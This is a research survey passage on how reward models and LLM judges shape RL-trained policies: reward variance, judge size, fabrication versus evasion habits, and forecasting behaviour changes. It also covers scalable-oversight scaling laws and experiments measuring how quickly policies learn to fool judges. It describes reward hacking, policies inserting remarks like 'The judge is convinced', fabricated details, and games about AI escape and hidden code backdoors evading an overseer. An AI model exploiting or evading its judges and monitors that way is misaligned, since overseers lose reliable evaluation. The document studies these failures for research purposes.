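A larger judge can also do worse when the format and the training method stay the same. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the judges checked answers to science questions against a list of criteria. Most were probes, small classifiers trained to predict from a frozen Qwen3 model's internal activations whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4o supplied the training labels and scored the final policies. Every run used the same 4B policy and GRPO settings.

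| Judge | Accuracy on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Final score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B model writing a verdict | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and criteria that it doesn't. The initial policy scored 0.232, and training with any of the judges raised that score. The probes became more accurate with size, but the policy's score peaked with the 1.7B probe and then fell. The 8B probe was the most accurate judge but produced the worst policy. Training with written verdicts from the same 8B model produced a better policy, although these verdicts were much less accurate on the fixed answers.

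One possible explanation for the reversal, mentioned earlier, is that the 8B probe gave nearly the same score to every answer in a group late in training. How the researchers fitted the classifiers may have contributed to this. The 1.7B probe used for policy training learned from 500 answers with 3,766 labels. An 8B Qwen3 model has 4,096 activations at each layer, so a linear classifier on one layer has more weights than that dataset has labels. It can fit the labels almost perfectly and become overconfident. This is less likely with the 1.7B model, which has 2,048 activations at each layer. If the researchers fitted all the probes to the same amount of data, the reversal could have occurred because the larger probes had too few labels.

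The accuracies in the table come from probes fitted to a larger dataset, so the 8B probe used in policy training may not have been equally accurate. In the human check, people preferred the 1.7B probe's policy to the initial policy in 72 of 100 cases, but they did not compare it with the policies trained with larger probes.

### Where the effect of size is consistent

The evidence that a larger reward model helps is strongest when the models compared share a family and a training recipe and the labels are reliable. Under those conditions, size helped scalar reward models on reasoning tasks, and it helped verdict-only judges on creative writing and general instructions. Where training lasted long enough for gold scores to decline, a larger judge raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

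The reversals have different possible causes, and most would be fairly cheap to investigate:

| Comparison that reversed | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 32B reward model worse than 9B on AlignBench | Noise or bias in the preference labels | Train both again on pairs where several annotators agree |
| 14B reasoning judge worse than 8B on creative writing | Chance | Repeat both runs with new seeds |
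| 8B probe worse than 1.7B on science questions | Too few labels for the larger probe | Fit both to several thousand answers and train the policy again |
| 14B verdict-only judge worse than a 4B reasoning judge on general instructions | The 4B judge imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning, and the policy then fooled that evaluator | Have people rate the saved answers |

Until someone runs these tests, a team that changes the task type, the labels or the judge's training method should compare at least two judge sizes again, because the best size may have changed.

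## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

A researcher who can't get the reward model from an earlier experiment will usually substitute one with a similar size or benchmark score. The substitute can still train a very different policy, because accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or which answers the reward model gets wrong, and both affect training.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

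Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the distance between scores. They measure it by reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers.

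Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Reward variance | | | 0.00006 | 0.23 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 67%, but its reward variance is almost 4,000 times Model A's.

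A language model computes a number for each option, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. In the simplest case every complete answer has its own logit $\theta_y$. The average reward then changes with that logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big).$$

The squared length of the whole gradient is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-\bar r)^2$. Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most the reward variance, $\sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)^2$, so the gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, true quality initially rises about 70 times as fast under model B as under model A. With unlimited training and no KL penalty, A would eventually lead to higher true quality, because its policy would settle on the third answer and B's on the second.

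A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training stays slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't: when reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. Their theorem concerns the time until the expected reward on a prompt has risen by a chosen amount. For a language model that writes one token at a time, that time is at least proportional to

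$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{init}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

The bound holds for the gold score as well as the proxy score. Cutting the variance by a factor of a million makes the minimum time 100 times as long. With one logit per answer, the minimum time scales as the variance to the power −1/2, so the same cut makes it 1,000 times as long.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate. Under these assumptions, low variance guarantees slow progress, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

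Two further theorems follow from this one, both for policies with one logit per answer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly, provided the inaccurate one scores a single good answer far above all the others. Which of two reward models is better can also depend on the policy, even if the policies start out equally good. If a reward model gives a high score to only one answer, a policy that almost never writes that answer gets nearly equal scores and learns very little. The theorems prove that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

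None of this applies to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for best-of-n, so a team that uses best-of-n to pick its reward model can't tell whether reinforcement learning with that model will be slow.

### When a proxy beat the true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold evaluator and trained five proxies on its labels. They varied how many training prompts had answers from the initial policy, a 2.8B Pythia model. The remaining prompts had answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by many models. They also built an artificial reward model by dividing the gold scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

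| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

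They then trained the policy against each of the seven for six epochs, with three runs each. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training on the shrunken gold scores raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. More surprisingly, one of the proxies also led to higher true quality than the unshrunken gold scores during the first couple of epochs, even though the gold scores were the measure of true quality.

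The table suggests why. Razin and colleagues rescaled every reward model so that its scores across all prompts and answers had a standard deviation of 1, so a within-prompt variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of the variation in the gold scores was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, and RLOO subtracts it. For the proxy trained only on the policy's own answers, more than 60% of the variation was within prompts and therefore useful for training.

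The proxies lost their lead in longer runs, where the gold score levelled off sooner under them and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also reached a given gold score at a smaller KL distance. Comparing policies at equal steps can therefore favour the reward model with more variance, while comparing them at equal KL distance favours the more accurate one.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

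For the three answers above, GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation turns model A's tiny differences into −0.90, 0.38 and 1.66, and model B's into −1.00, 1.08 and 0.87. The two training signals are now equally strong. With exact gradients, true quality would initially rise only about 14% faster under B, and A would be moving the policy towards the best answer.

This works only if A's small differences are meaningful. Suppose each score has an error of 0.01. After division, the error becomes 1.3 for model A, larger than most of its signal, but only 0.02 for model B. Razin and colleagues similarly note that when the true gradient is small, sampling noise can dominate its estimate, and multiplying all rewards by a constant magnifies the noise as well. In their preliminary experiments, such scaling did not change the trends.

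Their theorems cover the ordinary objective, without division. When they ran GRPO with publicly released reward models, the best reward model again depended on the policy. But they report no GRPO run with the shrunken gold scores. GRPO's division should almost completely undo the shrinkage, as long as the KL penalty is not included in the scores being divided. The slow training of that artificial model is therefore evidence about RLOO and similar algorithms, but probably little evidence about GRPO.

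Rescaling the whole reward model is less effective than rescaling each prompt's scores separately. In one variant, Razin and colleagues gave all their reward models the same average within-prompt variance. That can't fix the artificial model, because half its prompts would still have almost no spread in their scores, while the other half would have more than before. Researchers who report an average variance should also report the share of prompts where the scores barely differ.

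### How well accuracy predicts the result

After one epoch with the 2.8B policy, the gain in gold score had a correlation of −0.51 with the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback answers, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.83 with reward variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the negative correlations partly reflect the artificial reward model, which is designed to be perfectly accurate but to improve the policy slowly.

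Reward variance was a weaker predictor in three variants with a 1B policy, where its correlation with the gold gain was between 0.26 and 0.41. Averaging variance with accuracy predicted the gain better in every setting, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.94. The lowest correlation came from a variant in which the trained proxies all had similar variance, so variance could explain little of the difference in their gains. All these figures come from a handful of reward models, and a different selection could change them considerably.

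Of the five trained proxies, the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers and the lowest variance. Someone choosing a proxy by its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers would have picked it. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

A more accurate reward model does not always train a better policy, according to earlier studies including *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025). The less accurate of Raychev and colleagues' judge checkpoints also trained the better policy. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures of reward models with training results and found that accuracy on human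 preferences predicted those results best.

These findings can all be true. If the candidate reward models range from nearly random to very good, accuracy will separate the useless ones from the rest. If they are within a few points of each other in accuracy, differences in their variance and in the kinds of mistakes they make can easily outweigh the difference in accuracy. Researchers who want to match two reward models are nearly always choosing among candidates this close.

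A reward model's size is no better a guide to how well it trains a policy. Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models with scores on the RewardBench benchmark of 90.9 (3B parameters), 88.4 (2B), 74.5 (8B) and 65.4 (2B), so the largest ranked third. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it increased the reward it assigned the most, but the gold score didn't rise correspondingly because the model was inaccurate. No reward model was best for all the Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies.

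### Same accuracy, different habits

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues compared two equally accurate reward models, one built from a 1.7B Qwen3 model and the other from a 1B Llama 3.2 model. They trained both on comparisons from the same pool. With 20,000 comparisons each, the Qwen reward models averaged 86.6% accuracy on held-out pairs and the Llama reward models 79.7%. To match the accuracies, the researchers cut the Qwen model's data to 3,000 comparisons and chose a pair of reward models that each scored 79.8%. The two models' scores also correlated almost equally with the gold score, at 0.713 and 0.708.

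They trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each reward model, with three seeds per pairing. They then asked the policies 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and other things that don't exist. The last column gives the unsupported share of the proxy gain, as defined earlier.

| Policy | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things | Average answer length at the end, in tokens | Unsupported share of the proxy gain |
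|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (initial policy) | 10% | 83% | – | – |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% | 420 | 41% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% | 847 | 43% |
| Llama | None (initial policy) | 21% | 95% | – | – |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% | 308 | 61% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% | 553 | 66% |

With the Qwen reward model, both policies answered nearly everything and made up details almost every time. With the Llama reward model, they mostly explained how to look the answer up instead of answering. The unsupported share hardly differs between the two reward models for the same policy, so reporting only that share and accuracy would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

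The initial policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases, and the Qwen reward model raised both rates to nearly 100%. The Llama reward model had a larger effect. It made fabrication rarer, but the Llama policy's accuracy on ordinary factual questions fell from 35% to 2%.

The effect of formatting also differed between the reward models. When the researchers removed headers, lists and bold type from the answers and scored them again, the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen reward model lost 35% of its unsupported gain. With the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% of the gain for either policy.

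The experiment shows that two reward models can agree with the gold evaluator equally often and still train policies to respond in opposite ways to a question they can't answer. It doesn't show that Qwen reward models in general encourage fabrication or that Llama ones encourage evasion. All the reinforcement learning runs in this comparison used the same single reward model from each family, and either may be unusual. Matching their accuracy also meant training the Qwen model on 3,000 comparisons and the Llama model on 20,000, so the Qwen model's preference for fabrication might come from its small dataset rather than its pretraining.

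### Reward models that share a base with the policy

In Wang and colleagues' best-of-n experiments with the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, reward models overrated answers from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than reward models from other families did. This gap existed before any selection and barely changed as n grew to 256. It also appeared when either of the study's two gold models was used alone, so one gold model's family bias doesn't explain it.

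A constant reward bonus has little effect on training. If every answer the policy writes gets an extra 0.1, subtracting the group average removes it. The bonus matters when someone uses the reward model to compare policies, because it slightly inflates one policy's score relative to the others.

The amount of preference data mattered far more than sharing a family. With best-of-64, the unsupported share of the proxy gain averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for those trained on 20,000 and 17% for those trained on 80,000. Sharing a family changed this percentage by at most 2.7 points.

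This seems to conflict with Malik and colleagues' finding in *RewardBench 2* that a reward model from a different lineage can train a much worse policy. Training data could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained every reward model on equal shares of answers from all three families, so each was trained on answers like every policy's. Published reward models rarely have such balanced data, and one from another lineage may never have been trained on answers like the policy's. If that is the cause, adding the policy's answers to the training data would help more than changing the base model. However, all the models in Wang and colleagues' study had 1 to 2 billion parameters, so size could also explain the difference.

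### Forecasting the effect of a swap

A reward model's accuracy can't show what a policy will learn from it. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict this before a training run, using only answers from the current policy and their scores under the old and new reward models.

Let $f(y)$ be any countable feature of an answer, such as its length or its number of headers, and let $\Delta r = r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$. Suppose one small training step multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta A(y)}$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\eta$ the step size. To first order, the average of $f$ changes by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)$. Replacing the old reward model with the new one therefore changes the step by $\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,\Delta r)$. Over many steps and prompts, the forecast is

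$$\Delta \bar f \approx \kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

with the covariance taken among answers to the same prompt and $\kappa$ a constant fitted to earlier runs.

In the three-answer example, switching from model A to model B changes the scores by −0.50, 0.49 and 0.38. If the answers contain 0, 4 and 1 headers, the covariance is 0.70, and the policy should start to use more headers. This is true even if model B doesn't reward headers themselves, because the answers whose scores went up happen to contain them.

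Wang and colleagues tested the forecast by deliberately editing a reward model. They retrained it in eight versions that scored headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries or lists of resources higher or lower than before. As a control, they retrained a ninth version to reproduce the original scores. They then trained each of six versions of a 1.7B policy for another 200 steps against each of the nine reward models, for a total of 54 runs. They fixed every forecast in advance. With two of the eight edits, answers grew until many hit the length limit, so the main analysis covers only the other six edits, under a rule set beforehand.

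The covariance forecast got the direction of change right in all 20 cases where it predicted the same direction for all six policies. It explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. A more obvious method, deleting a feature from an answer and measuring how far the score falls, explained only 50%, mostly because it explained just 7% of the change in length, compared with 84% for the covariance forecast. Deleting the headers from a long answer doesn't show that long answers with headers now score higher.

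The same weakness may explain a puzzling result in the earlier fabrication experiments. On the initial Llama policy's answers, the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations above an honest admission of uncertainty, yet training against it made fabrication much rarer. That comparison leaves out other kinds of answer, such as advice on where to look, which may have scored even higher than invented details.

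The researchers also tested the forecast on ordinary replacements, swapping in three stronger reward models, two built on Qwen and one on Llama. With its constants still fitted to the artificial edits, the forecast explained 66% of the change in behaviour. For GRPO, the forecast first divides each score by the standard deviation for its prompt, and it explained 75% of the change caused by the artificial edits.

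Predicting whether answers get better is harder. The same formula can be applied with the gap between proxy and gold score in place of $f$. Over steps 20 to 30, its ranking of the six artificial edits by how much they widened that gap had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77 because the observed ranking had reversed, so a 30-step pilot run would have been just as misleading. For the three real replacements, the early order held to the end.

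It is still unclear why some rankings reverse. In the first experiments, policies moved further from their starting point after edits that lowered the score of headers, and the gap grew most in the runs that moved furthest. A follow-up experiment compared an increase and a decrease of equal size in that score. It confirmed the extra movement but not the expected extra loss in gold score. After a decrease, the covariance also changed as the policy moved, doubling at one KL penalty and changing sign at another. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the covariance at a later checkpoint.

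The researchers also tested how much of the effect came from the spread of the scores, since some edited reward models had up to 1.56 times the control's within-prompt spread. Under RLOO, more spread acts like a higher learning rate. After they equalised the spread, the extra length relative to the control in the three runs that had the most spread fell from 134 tokens to 68, partly because answers in the new control runs were 15 to 22 tokens longer than before. The ranking by gap still reversed, so spread didn't cause the reversal.

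All these tests used one small policy and closely related reward models. The method needs only about 16 answers per prompt and one round of scoring with each reward model, so it is practical to try on other policies and reward models.

### What to report

The covariance formula also implies that two reward models are strictly matched if their scores for the answers to each prompt differ only by a constant. Every covariance with the difference is then zero, so both models push the policy in the same direction at the same speed. With GRPO's division, the scores may also differ by a positive factor for each prompt. Real reward models will never meet this standard exactly, but a paper can report how far a substitute departs from it.

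| What to report | How to measure it | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, parameter count, number of comparisons and whose answers they contain | From the training records | Equal accuracy hides unequal data, as with the 3,000 and 20,000 comparisons |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Gold labels on pairs sampled from the initial policy and from later checkpoints | A good benchmark score hides poor judgement of the answers that occur in training |
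| Reward variance within prompts, and the share of prompts with almost none | Several answers per prompt, after scaling all scores to a common standard deviation | One policy learns faster, and a comparison at equal steps favours it |
| Whether the algorithm divides by the standard deviation | From the training code | The same difference in variance matters in one study and not in another |
| How scores vary with length, formatting, refusals and invented facts | Covariance within prompts, on the same answers | Policies with similar gold scores behave differently |

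The most useful data to publish are the raw data behind these figures, which are the prompts, about 16 of the policy's answers to each, and the reward model's score for every answer. Anyone looking for a substitute reward model can then score the same answers with a candidate and calculate the differences, even if the original is no longer available. A second set from a late checkpoint would also help, because two reward models that score the initial policy's answers similarly may score the policy's answers differently 200 steps later.

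## Changing the policy while the reward model stays fixed

If two policies train against the same reward model, the difference between their results comes from the policies. But a larger policy differs from a smaller one in several ways. It usually starts out better, so it has less to gain. It may drift from its starting point faster or slower. It writes different answers, which the reward model may score more or less accurately. It may also be better at finding answers that the reward model overrates, which is the usual worry when a strong policy has a weak supervisor.

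### Early comparisons of policy size

In 2022, Gao and colleagues optimised two policies, with 1.2B and 6B parameters, against the same 12M reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, most visibly with best-of-n, but the two gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold score was also almost the same for both policies. A repeat with a 3B reward model gave similar results.

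After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 6B policy had moved a shorter KL distance than the 1.2B policy. Anyone comparing the two at equal steps might have mistaken this shorter distance for evidence that larger policies resist overoptimisation.

Two policies can have the same gap between proxy and gold gains but overoptimise by different amounts when the gap is measured as a share of the proxy gain. Suppose a small policy's proxy score rises by 1.5 and its gold score by 1.0, while a large policy's proxy score rises by 1.0 and its gold score by 0.5. The gap is 0.5 for both, but it is 33% of the small policy's proxy gain and 50% of the large policy's.

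Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply be a better model of the human-written answers it first learned from. In the formula for the ideal policy given earlier, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{init}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, increasing the policy's size would then change $\pi_{\text{init}}$ but not how strongly the reward reweights it. They used only two policy sizes and did not test this.

Testing two policy sizes also can't rule out a sudden change at a larger size. Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had reported such changes in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In some of their reinforcement learning environments, exploitation of a faulty reward rose abruptly as agents became more capable.

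*Does RLHF Scale?* tested a wider range of policy sizes in 2024. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 points for a 200B one. Gains also shrank with policy size under a 200B reward model, even though it was at least as large as every policy.

Part of this decline could be because the larger policy started with better scores and had less room to improve. The 9B policy started with an average of 32 on the three benchmarks, and training removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy would have had to start at about 71 for its gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, which would have been very high for a model of that time. The better start therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline. But benchmark gains don't measure exploitation, because a policy can gain little either by exploiting the reward model's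 errors or because the reward model can't distinguish the policy's good answers from its very good ones.

### Two accounts of exploitation

Researchers have proposed two explanations of how fast and how far a policy exploits a judge. In the gap account, this depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy, while in the judge account it depends on the quality of the judge itself.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, provide the mathematics for the gap account. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it, and give each an Elo rating for its role. With $E_J$ the overseer's rating and $E_P$ that of the model it oversees, the overseer succeeds with probability

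$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_P - E_J)/400}}.$$

An overseer's chance of success depends only on the difference between the ratings, so one that is 400 points behind succeeds about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. Engels and colleagues relate them to general capability, for which they use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Between a lower and an upper plateau, they assume a straight line for each role. If $c_J$ and $c_P$ are the general capabilities of the two models, then

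$$E_J - E_P = (a_J - a_P) + m_J c_J - m_P c_P.$$

The two accounts are special cases of this formula. If the slopes $m_J$ and $m_P$ are equal, only the capability gap $c_J - c_P$ matters. If $m_P$ is zero, a more capable policy is no better at fooling the judge, and only the judge's capability matters. An experiment therefore has to measure both slopes by changing both the judge and the policy.

Engels and colleagues did this with prompted language models in four games. When the overseen model was 400 points ahead in general capability, they estimated that oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a role-play about an AI trying to escape, 10.0% in a search for hidden backdoors in code, and 13.5% in the party game Mafia. The estimate for debates was 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. These success rates already allow for a chain of intermediate overseers,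 each supervising a slightly stronger model, and they generally fall as the capability gap widens.

The slopes are weaker evidence for the gap account than the success rates are. In the escape game and in debates about a set of factual questions, more capable overseers did better, but more capable opponents did hardly any better. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no more likely to get past the overseer. None of these models was trained against its overseer, so we also can't tell from the games what a policy would discover over hundreds of training steps.

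*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides evidence from actual training. The researchers weakened a frozen judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than fifty words. With ordinary single-player training, the policy then exploited the judge faster, and its solutions included remarks such as "The judge is convinced". The paper describes reward hacking as a problem that worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. But the policy was the same in both conditions, so weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap between it and the policy, and either could explain the faster exploitation.

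### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang designed the October 2026 maths experiments to distinguish between the two accounts. The 0.5B and 1.5B policies both trained against Qwen2.5 judges of 1.5B, 3B and 7B and against a 3B Llama judge. The 0.5B policy also trained against an 8B Llama judge and OLMo-2 judges of 1B and 7B, and the 1.5B policy against a 0.6B Qwen3 judge. Each of the twelve pairings had two to four runs.

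Wang measures a judge's quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how the judge ranks solutions, so a tendency to give high or low scores doesn't affect it.

To measure exploitation, Wang set an acceptance threshold for each pairing before training, so that the judge accepted 80% of the correct answers. If the judge then accepts a share $F_0$ of the wrong answers at the start and $F$ later on, the fooled fraction is

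$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

With the 0.5B policy, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and about 86% late in training. The policy had therefore learned to make the judge accept about 81% of the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start. Wang measures the depth of exploitation by the plateau, which is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150, and the speed by the number of steps until $h$ reaches 0.3 or 0.5.

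The judge's lead over the policy also needs a number. Wang uses

$$\text{lead} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{acc}}{1-\text{acc}},$$

where acc is the share of held-out problems that the policy initially solves. It was 33% for the 0.5B policy and 61% for the 1.5B one. According to the gap account, a judge with a larger lead should hold out longer and be harder to fool. Wang chose two pairs of pairings in advance to test this:

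| Pair | Pairing | Judge's lead | Steps to $h = 0.3$ | Steps to $h = 0.5$ | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 2.40 | 17 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B policy, 7B judge | 1.49 | 45 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B policy, 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 14 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B policy, 3B judge | 0.99 | 23 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the policy fooled the judge sooner and to a greater extent when the judge's lead was larger. The ratio of judge size to policy size gives the same ordering as the lead, so measuring the gap in parameters doesn't support the gap account either. Faster movement per step doesn't fully explain the difference, because in the first pair the 0.5B policy reached $h = 0.3$ at a KL distance of 5 to 7 nats, while the 1.5B policy reached it at 13 to 16.

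### Why the correlation does not settle it

Across all twelve pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). A rank correlation compares only the order of the pairings, so a value near −1 would mean that judges with a higher AUC almost always had a lower plateau. The plateau's correlation with the lead was weaker (−0.30), and its interval included zero. The number of steps to $h = 0.3$ had correlations of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the lead, and both intervals included zero.

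These figures seem to favour the judge account, but the twelve pairings provide less information about the gap than their number suggests. For a single policy, the lead is the AUC on a different scale minus a constant, so both measures rank its judges identically. Among the seven pairings with the 0.5B policy, the plateau therefore has the same rank correlation, −0.89, with both measures. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the accounts, and any difference between those policies, such as how they write solutions, could affect the result. The 95% interval for the difference between the two plateau correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Wang concludes that the data can't formally separate the accounts for either depth or speed.

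AUC doesn't explain everything about the judges either. The 0.5B policy trained against three judges of 7B or 8B, each about 15 or 16 times its own size:

| Judge | AUC | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The size gap can't explain this spread, because it is nearly the same in all three pairings. The order is consistent with the judges' AUCs, but the Llama and OLMo-2 judges differ by only 0.013 in AUC, while their plateaus differ by 0.18. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply, although the evidence for OLMo-2 is borderline.

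If the gap mattered most, the 0.6B Qwen3 judge, the only one smaller than its policy, should have been the easiest to fool. The 1.5B policy reached $h = 0.3$ after 18 steps with this judge and 17 with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, and the plateaus were 0.98 and 0.965 respectively. This is weak evidence against the gap account, because a plateau of 0.965 leaves almost no room for a worse result. The small judge also solved nearly as many problems as the policy, so it wasn't much weaker at the task. It was fooled much sooner and more deeply than the 3B Llama judge, which had almost the same AUC, but that could be an effect of the gap, the model family or the prompt format.

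### How the threshold changed the answer

The most direct test of policy size holds the judge constant and compares the two policies. Four judges allow this comparison:

| Judge | Steps to $h = 0.3$, 0.5B and 1.5B policy | Steps to $h = 0.5$, 0.5B and 1.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B and 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14, 17 | 19, 21 | 0.98, 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19, 34 | 39, 46 | 0.83, 0.80 |
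| Qwen2.5 3B | 17, 23 | 26, 37 | 0.82, 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49, 45 | 192, 90 | 0.37, 0.41 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the larger policy seems to fool the 7B judge in less than half the time. The decision rule Wang had fixed in advance therefore led to the conclusion that policy size matters only under a strong judge. This would have mattered to anyone planning to supervise a capable policy, but at a threshold of 0.3 the difference almost disappears. The larger effects are then under the two 3B judges and in the opposite direction, with the larger policy taking about 30% longer to fool the Qwen judge and about 80% longer to fool the Llama judge.

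The reason is that 0.5 lies just above the level at which exploitation of the 7B judge stopped rising, so whether a run crosses it depends largely on small fluctuations. Three of the four runs with the 0.5B policy never did, so the figure of 192 steps relies on a statistical model's estimate of when they might have. Labelling errors also distorted the results. Wang checked 50 supposedly wrong answers that the 7B judge had accepted from the 1.5B policy, and found that 12 were correct but the marking program had misread them. With a better marking rule, the two plateaus were equal, and Wang rejected the result from the original rule.

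A threshold in the middle of the rise would have avoided this problem, but researchers may not know where the curve levels off before they run the experiment. They can do a pilot run to find out, or they can report several thresholds or the whole curve.

### A control with true rewards

A policy that doesn't improve under a judge might not have improved under any reward. Wang's runs with the answer key as the reward test this. In those runs, the 1.5B policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). Under the judges, no pairing's average gain exceeded 3.7 points at any checkpoint. The judges are therefore a likely reason for the 1.5B policy's lack of progress.

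The 0.5B policy showed no detectable gain even when trained on the true reward (2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9). The training may have been too short for it to learn much, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is weak evidence about those judges.

Without this control, researchers comparing policy sizes could easily attribute a difference to the wrong cause. The earlier finding that larger policies gain less from a fixed reward model would be easier to interpret if each policy had also been trained on the gold score. If the larger policy gained less there too, the cause would be its starting point or the training procedure, rather than the reward model scoring a stronger policy less accurately.

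Wang's accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes its most likely next word. After 50 steps with the 3B Qwen judge, the 1.5B policy's random samples were correct 23 points more often, but its greedy answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving the answers it was already most likely to give. The same thing happened early in the runs with true rewards. Researchers who measure one policy by sampling and another by greedy decoding, or who rely on training accuracy alone, could mistake this consistency for learning.

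### What these runs leave open

Wang's paper is a single-author preprint. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang fixed the plan for each stage before its runs and reports the deviations, including endpoints added after some results were known. These precautions make selective reporting less likely, but they can't make up for the small number of runs.

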